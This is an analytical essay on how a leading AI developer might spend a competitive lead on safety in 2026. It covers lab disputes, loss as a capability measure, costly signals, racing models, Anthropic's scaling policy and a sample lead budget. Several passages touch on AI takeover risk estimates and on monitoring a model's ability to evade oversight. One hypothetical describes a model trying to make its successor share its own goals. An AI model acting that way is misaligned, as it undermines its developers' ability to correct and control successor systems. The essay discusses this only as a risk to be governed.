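Evaluators depend on staff who know which records matter and are willing to discuss them. The limits on what staff may discuss can be unclear, as a dispute at OpenAI in October showed. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

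The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

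Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to protect secrets even from trusted evaluators, and a researcher may have good reason to tell an evaluator something that embarrasses the company. But if staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, evaluators will probably hear less. A developer that wants others to believe it is cautious should write down what employees may share, let evaluators contact them without a manager present, and refer disputes to someone outside the chain of command.

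Whistleblowers matter most when a company hides information from its auditors. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18 percent. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but for this reason are unsure how well they work. Whistleblowing could become less effective as AI agents take over more of the work, because a secret run would need fewer people.

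### The dispute over a yardstick

Even perfect access wouldn't help companies agree on a limit if they had no common way to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers could use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

A perplexity of 2 means that a model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss:

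perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures it after pretraining and before RL, on its own code, which it has kept out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open maths problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). These figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki expects the next important change in capability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and the advances needed to reach it are conceivable as early as 2027.

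Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a broader proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable AI can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not give a number for the first limit, say who would check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

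Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss has three serious weaknesses as the basis for a limit.

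The most important weakness of loss as a measure is that it misses progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

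Kaplan also warned that companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The gap between 0.76 and 0.70 is only 0.06, so a company that inflated its reported loss by 0.03 would hide half of that progress.

A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more RL, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

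Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own private code and models divide text into fragments in different ways. An auditor could make the comparison fairer by testing every model on the same unpublished text and calculating the loss per character. A company whose training data happened to resemble the test would still have an advantage, and the test wouldn't measure RL at all.

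Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, made similar criticisms but still found the measure useful, and wanted companies to publish their scores even before anyone could compare them. OpenAI's figures showed little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a large improvement by GPT-6.2. Someone tracking only the loss would have missed most of the progress in that period. Mowshowitz also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who considered perplexity a natural metric for many possible limits.

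Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly than loss does, but they are much harder for outsiders to check. An evaluator with access to the pre-RL model could measure its loss on a fixed text fairly quickly. Estimating how much a model speeds up research requires internal records and a good deal of judgement, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. A workable limit would probably use loss as an early warning and give embedded evaluators the final decision.

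### Costly signals

Until better checks exist, rivals have to judge a developer partly by what it is willing to give up. A costly signal is an action that only a sincere developer would take, because a bluffing one would lose more than it gained.

Suppose a six-week pause sets a developer back three weeks, and rivals respond by giving up five weeks of progress. A bluffer, meaning a developer that cared nothing about safety, would still gain two weeks on them, so rivals could infer nothing about the developer's motives from the pause. If rivals gave up only one week, a bluffer would lose two weeks overall, so the pause would be better evidence that the developer cares about safety. If nobody can check whether training stopped, a bluffer can announce a pause and keep training, giving up almost nothing.

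Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That was probably true, but OpenAI also had to repair its test environments, so rivals can't attribute the whole pause to restraint. Anthropic's delay until January is a better signal of restraint because no particular incident forced it.

Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for the announcement. Its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), though they had recently fallen below their first public price and may have risen for other reasons. If announcing a delay raises a company's value, the signal costs the company less than it appears to.

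The 14-day wait is an even smaller sacrifice, since it would delay progress by little more than two days if a new model made research 20 percent faster. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The promise has some value as a trial of the rule, but rivals can learn very little from it about how much of its lead Anthropic would give up.

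Giving away useful information can also be a costly signal. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. This put OpenAI at a disadvantage whatever its motives, and rivals could see that it had. But publishing the figures didn't slow anything down.

A developer can also set up penalties for breaking its promise. It could sign a contract that lets an evaluator publicly report a violation without the company's approval, or put money in a fund and forfeit it if it restarts training early. Since Anthropic sells shares to the public, a false statement about a major delay could also expose it to lawsuits from investors. These arrangements hurt a dishonest company much more than an honest one, so they are better signals than a pause that harms both equally.

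### How a rival might respond

When a leader slows down, a rival can slow down too or try to overtake it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. It did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted the option of slowing down, not an immediate pause.

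The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept individual companies from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both be better off cooperating but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, which shows interest in an agreement but doesn't show that OpenAI would keep to one.

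Repetition can make cooperation possible, because a company could slow down for one month, check whether its rival did the same, and keep going slowly only if it had. The AI Futures Project thinks that risk assessments trusted by all sides could support this kind of gradual de-escalation, but it considers the arrangement fragile because one company could restart the race by breaking it.

The evidence from 2026 that companies match each other's caution is encouraging on disclosure but much weaker on slowing training. Twelve days after Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, Kaplan published Anthropic's and called it a response in kind. Nobody has shown that either company slowed its training because the other had, and both had security problems of their own to fix that summer.

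A rival already working at full pace can't speed up much when it learns of a pause, but it can take more risks. If it had been too far behind to win, it might have tested its models carefully and accepted second place. Once the leader pauses, it may be able to take first place by cutting a month of testing.

How foreign rivals respond to a pause might depend on which of them can see it. The AI Futures Project hopes that China would follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI development to be safe. If China didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. This plan would require the US government to have an accurate view of Chinese progress, and China to have enough evidence of the American slowdown to trust it.

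### When information makes a race more dangerous

Knowing more about rivals can make a race less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows this with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

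A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The outcome depends on what the teams know. In the table, *n* is the number of teams and Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second-place team. Safety cannot exceed 1. The last column gives the average risk for two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

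| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | *μ*/(*ne*) | 0 percent |
| Only its own capability | *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*) | 33 percent |
| Every team's capability | Δ/*e* | 42 percent |

The last formula shows how a lead lets the leader be more cautious. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can narrowly overtake it by choosing a level slightly below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is the better choice if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader loses the race if it chooses a safety level above Δ/*e*.

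Suppose full safety would take six months and the leader is three months ahead, so Δ is 0.5. If the follower would hate to lose (*e* = 1), the leader can manage only half of full safety. If the follower minds half as much (*e* = 0.5), the leader can manage all of it. Reducing hostility between rivals can therefore help as much as doubling the lead.

More information is dangerous because it lets close rivals learn that they are close. If a team that doesn't know where it stands cuts safety, it accepts a certain loss of safety for a slightly better chance of winning. When two teams know they are almost level, a small cut in safety decides the race, so each has a reason to cut safety further than the other. A team that learns it is far ahead can be more careful, but it can't go beyond full safety, so the gain is limited.

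The pattern has exceptions. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is about 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know everyone's. There is still no risk when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. More teams and more enmity can raise the risk, especially when differences in capability are small compared with what a team gains by skimping on safety.

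These results rest on strong assumptions. The teams choose once, at the same time, and can't respond to each other or make binding agreements. Only one team wins, and only its AI can cause a disaster. Safety work always slows a team down, and no team learns anything useful from a rival's technology. Real developers release many models, copy each other and can change course after a warning.

The information in the model is also about capability, not caution. If both teams could prove that they had adopted full safety, the more capable one would still win, and there would be no disaster. The leader would be better off than in a race where teams cut corners on safety, and so would the follower, unless it considered losing as bad as a disaster. So rivals should benefit from knowing that a developer is being careful, even if knowing exactly how far ahead it is would make them more reckless.

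Publishing loss figures shows rivals how strong a company's pretrained models are, but little about its precautions. It would be safer for companies to give the figures to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could then tell every company whether its rivals were meeting the agreed safety standard, without revealing how close the race was.

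## Putting the measures together for a six-month lead

A developer with a six-month lead could take all four measures, but it has to decide when to start and how much of the lead to use. A company that puts off these decisions until it has a dangerous model will make them when the pressure is greatest. Anthropic has at least written down when it would start.

### Anthropic's lead commitment

The commitment is in an appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Because the commitment covers development,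 Anthropic could not meet it by withholding a model from customers while using that model to build the next one.

Under the policy, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The threshold also covers the doubling of the pace of AI progress described earlier, if further acceleration seems likely. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI could dramatically speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors kept overall progress steady. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

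The policy doesn't specify how long a lead must be to count as significant. With a six-month lead, Anthropic could spend three months if it drew the line at three, or five if it drew the line at one. The policy also doesn't define "soon" or "clear evidence", and leaves such questions to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They review the case about risk, but the policy doesn't require them to check the size of the lead.

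The commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close, and the company expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. A second commitment applies when every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures. Anthropic would then match those measures, delaying its own work if necessary. Neither commitment requires a delay if a close rival has weak safety measures, or if Anthropic can't tell how good they are. That is the most likely situation in 2026, because American developers are so close together.

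Anthropic can still slow down when the policy doesn't require it to, and says it would strongly consider doing so. Its six-week delay in November seems to be an example, since the company had decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold.

### The pause commitment it replaced

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, promised more. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each would need, and Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception to this commitment at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the levels without equivalent protection.

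Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Suppose a new model needs protection from state hackers, the protection isn't ready, and a careless rival is two months behind. The old policy required Anthropic to pause unless it invoked the exception, in which case it would have acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Under the new policy, Anthropic could decide that two months is not a significant lead, continue, and explain its reasoning in a risk report.

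Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the commitment openly, which is the option they prefer. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because the admission would have triggered very burdensome measures. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that some of the 11 companies with similar policies will weaken theirs without becoming more transparent.

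thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by Mowshowitz, is harsher. Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the commitment later, but considers it a broken promise that people had relied on. The post quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic telling a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast. Yet Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

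Some defenders went further than Williams and Freund. The researcher known as davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns no longer had a plausible path to an international agreement, and that in 2026 "racing is the right move". Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, but that the new commitments still had some weight because outsiders could verify more. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at substantial cost. Anthropic has come closest with the six-week November delay, which may be too short to count.

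The new commitment is easier to believe because a company is more likely to keep a promise that ends when its lead does than one that could leave it unable to compete. But Anthropic can also avoid the commitment too easily by deciding that its lead is small. It could fix much of this by defining a significant lead, for example as anything over three months, and by letting an outside evaluator estimate the lead.

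### Spending early or late

Under its commitment, Anthropic would spend its lead late, when AI can do most of the company's research. The main argument for waiting is that AI systems could then do much of the safety work too, so more of it would get done each month. Researchers could also study the dangerous systems themselves instead of weaker ones that may behave differently.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political support they need. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for it. In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment. Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a company with limited compute, and in Plan E hardly anyone does it. A six-month lead fits Plan C, in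 which the company hurries to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the work from people.

A company following such a plan would start preparing now, while its models are too weak to take over or to transform safety research. Once AI had roughly tripled the amount of work its researchers could do, it would put more effort into controlling its models and getting good safety research out of them. It would keep making them more capable until they were able to do both AI research and safety research by themselves. Then it would pause and spend most of its lead finding out whether people could trust them to do that work, before handing over the job of building their successors.

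The company should still have some of its lead left when it hands over the work to AI systems. Those systems will need time to make their successors safe, and they will have to race from the first day if rivals are about to overtake the company. The reserve gives them that time, and it also covers mistakes in measuring the lead.

The company has to stop sooner if it can't control models that capable. It should also stop sooner if its lead is large enough for two pauses, or if its security is so poor that its follower gets most of its progress by stealing, because slowing down early then uses up little of its lead. It might have a reason to stop later if it could safely control still more capable models. But people would have to understand and check those models' research, so models that do research faster might not produce usable results any sooner.

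A developer that waits to spend its lead may no longer have one later. Suppose AI makes safety research 1.2 times as fast today and will make it three times as fast later. A month of lead would then produce as much safety research as 1.2 months without AI if spent now, or three months if spent later. If the developer has less than a 40 percent chance (1.2 ÷ 3) of still being ahead and willing to slow down, it should spend the month now. The order among American companies changed within nine months in 2026, so a chance below 40 percent is quite possible. Early safety work also has more time to lead to further discoveries.

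The AI Futures Project favours spending the lead late but sees a similar danger in waiting. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or AI may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that the first one has arrived. The group is confident that companies should slow down sharply at about the point where they would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. In August 2026, some members thought that slowing down that sharply straight away was clearly worthwhile, while others thought it would do little good. They all supported a moderate trial slowdown, because companies and regulators need practice.

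A company that had already sorted its workloads and rehearsed a shutdown, which OpenAI had not done by July, might finish a four-week stop in three weeks, saving a week of its lead. It therefore makes sense to use a little of the lead early, on measures that also prepare the company, and to keep the full stops for later.

### A sample budget

This example doesn't describe any real company's plans. A developer has a six-month lead and keeps two months in reserve, which leaves four months to spend. Its follower works at full pace. The measures that slow the developer down happen one after another.

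The developer begins by moving a quarter of its capability research compute to safety for eight months. If the pace of research varies with the square root of compute, its capability research continues at 0.75^0.5, or about 0.87, of full pace. The developer loses about 0.13 months of lead each month, or 1.1 months in all.

The developer then finishes a model and waits six weeks for test results before it starts the next run. If all other progress stops during the wait, this uses 1.5 months of the lead. The tests reveal a problem in its training environments, so it pauses all development to rebuild them, which uses another month. It also delays the model's public release by three months, but this uses no more of the lead because development continues during the delay, except for the pause already counted.

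| Measure | Length | Lead used, follower at full pace | Lead used, follower at half pace during the stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a quarter of research compute | 8 months | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Holding the next run for tests | 6 weeks | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Pausing all development | 1 month | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Delaying public release | 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3.6** | **2.3** |
| Left from a six-month lead | | 2.4 | 3.7 |
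| Left from a three-month lead | | −0.6 | 0.7 |

With the follower at full pace, the developer has 2.4 months left, only about 12 days more than its reserve. If the pause overran by two weeks, the developer would have to use some of the reserve.

Measures that overlap use up less of the lead than the table shows. If both stops fell within the eight months of the compute transfer, the transfer would slow development for only the other five and a half months. It would then take 0.7 months of the lead instead of 1.1, and the total would fall to 3.2 months. An outsider who added up the announced measures without checking the dates would overestimate how much of its lead the developer had given up.

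The compute transfer produces the most safety research per month of lead. Suppose safety starts with 6 percent of research compute, Anthropic's figure for one week in July. Moving a quarter of the rest to safety raises its share to about 30 percent, five times the original. If the speed of safety research also grows with the square root of compute, it rises about 2.2 times, and over eight months the developer gains nearly ten extra months of safety work for 1.1 months of lead. Giving safety all the research compute during the one-month pause would make it about four times as fast, but would add only three months of work for 1.0 month of lead. Because each additional chip helps less than the one before, moving some of the compute for many months yields more safety work per month of lead than moving all of it briefly.

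This comparison leaves out the main reason to pause, which is to stop a more dangerous model from arriving before the company is ready. It also leaves out how much AI could help with safety research during a late pause. If that help tripled the speed of the work, the month would be a much better use of the lead.

### How far to trust the square root

The square root is a convenient assumption, with little evidence for that exact figure. Greenblatt's equation for the pace of software progress, described earlier, raises compute to the power 0.45, which is also an estimate. With that exponent, the transfer would set the developer back by just under 1.0 month. Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, which supports diminishing returns but doesn't show how strong they are.

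If progress fell in proportion to compute, the transfer would take 2.0 months of the lead and the whole plan would take 4.5, half a month more than the developer had available. The same would happen under Greenblatt's equation if a quarter of the capability researchers moved to safety along with the chips. A developer could learn more by comparing its own pace of progress before and after a small transfer, although a few months of results would be noisy.

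### If the other estimates are wrong

A developer that assumes its follower will slow to half pace during the stops will expect to have 3.7 months of lead left. It might then stop for another 3.4 months to use up the 1.7 months above its reserve. If the follower was working at full pace, the developer would end up almost a month behind. It is safer to plan for a follower at full pace, since any slowdown would then leave the developer with more lead than it planned for.

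A mistake about the lead itself does more damage. Suppose the developer thinks it is six months ahead but is actually three months ahead. After setting aside its reserve, it has only one month to spend, and the compute transfer alone uses slightly more than that. When the tests finish, the developer has less than two weeks of lead left, and the follower overtakes it about 13 days into the pause. By the end, the developer is a little over two weeks behind. If the follower had worked at half pace during the stops, the developer would still be about three weeks ahead, with most of its reserve gone.

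This budget keeps the developer in first place only if its actual lead is longer than 3.6 months, and it preserves the whole reserve only if the lead is at least 5.6 months. Most 2026 estimates put the United States four to nine months ahead of China. At four months, the budget would leave a lead of less than two weeks. A single American company could rarely follow this budget and stay first, because its nearest domestic rival is usually less than 3.6 months behind.

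Doing the eight-month transfer before the two stops gives the developer some protection. It loses lead slowly during the transfer, so it has time to measure the lead again before committing to a full stop. If it had begun with the stops, it would have had only half a month of lead left after ten weeks. It should estimate its lead again before each stop, and decide in advance how small a lead would make it shorten or cancel that stop.

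A developer that uses up its lead before finishing its safety work can speed up again. It could also let the rival pass, put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to the new leader. This would be an unusually strong signal that it took the danger seriously. But a rival in a hurry might ignore safety methods that slowed it down, and few chief executives would willingly give up first place.

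### Limiting risk instead of counting months

A budget in months treats every month of progress as equally dangerous. The AI Futures Project would ideally have the US government limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work in a coming period will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The government would require the company to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a limit.

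The company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. If it caught a model trying to make its successor share its own goals, it would have to withdraw the model and fix the problem, because slowing down alone would not lower the risk enough. It would also have a reason to use safer methods that were only a tenth as efficient. To get a low risk estimate, it might need plans for emergencies, such as a training run that produces an unexpectedly capable model, and a named person authorized to switch a model off.

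In the group's example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming the best experts at virtually every intellectual task. Imaginary assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent at full speed, and about 40 percent under a risk limit that still keeps the United States ahead of China. The group calculates that with three frontier companies, the limit would be roughly 1 percent per company per month.

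These percentages are judgements given "for the sake of example", with no data behind them. The arithmetic roughly works for 18 months, since three companies at 1 percent a month each would produce a total takeover risk of about 42 percent (1 − 0.99^54, where 54 is three companies times 18 months). But a limit that slowed companies down would lengthen the period. If the period grew to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

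Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk run from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. The highest estimate matches the AI Futures Project's figure, but this only weakly confirms it, because nobody can check either number against past cases. Still, the estimates show that people who have thought hard about spending a lead expect a great deal of risk to remain. For comparison, American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

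A risk limit also depends heavily on the assessors. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. The limit would give companies little reason to do alignment research that might take years to produce useful results. A developer acting alone could still use the idea by measuring how many months of its lead each slowdown would take up, and asking outside assessors which would reduce the risk most.

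### Relying on a last-minute slowdown

The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027* in 2025, a scenario about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its better ending, developers pause on their own at the last minute to solve alignment. Kokotajlo, who led the work, does not recommend this. According to the summary of a September 2025 interview with podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he called the ending a "terrifying path" and wanted international coordination instead, with hardware that lets countries check each other's compliance. He put the chance of reaching such a future at roughly 25 to 30 percent.

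A last-minute pause is frightening because four things have to go right. The developer has to recognise the right moment, have the lead it thinks it has, keep its weights from being stolen, and finish the safety work within a few months. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of success, all four would succeed only about 24 percent of the time. Security may be the weakest of the four. Kokotajlo said security staff at AI companies had told him that Chinese intelligence had probably already got into their systems and could take what it wanted.

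The group's later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development in place of a race. That would give researchers about 20 times as long as a six-month lead would. A developer that saves most of its lead for late use therefore has good reason to work for an agreement in the meantime and treat its own pause as a fallback.

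### A checklist for an outside judge

An evaluator, regulator or journalist could use these questions to judge whether a developer is really spending its lead on caution:

1. **Who is the follower, and how long would it need to catch up?** Ask for the lowest credible estimate as well as the central one, and redo the budget with it. A gap in test scores is not enough.
2. **What starts the slowdown?** There should be a written trigger, with someone outside the development team who can declare that the company has reached it.
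3. **How large is the reserve?** Find out whether the developer set it before slowing down, and who can approve using it.
4. **How much did development slow?** Compare the compute and staff used for capability work before and during the measure. If neither changed, the developer has probably spent no lead, though it may still have reduced misuse by delaying release.
5. **Does the developer count the same month twice?** Check the dates for overlaps, and look for work it moved to another team or an outside company.
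6. **Does the plan need a favourable assumption?** Recalculate it with the follower at full pace and with no progress recovered after a pause.
7. **What did the time buy?** The developer should be able to name the safety work it finished, and explain why it could not have done that work at full speed.
8. **Is there enough left for later?** A developer that has already used most of its lead will have little to spend when its models can automate research. One that has never practised slowing down may not manage it then.
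9. **What happens if the lead runs out first?** Look for an answer written in advance. If the developer would simply resume, ask what risk it would be accepting and who would have to agree.
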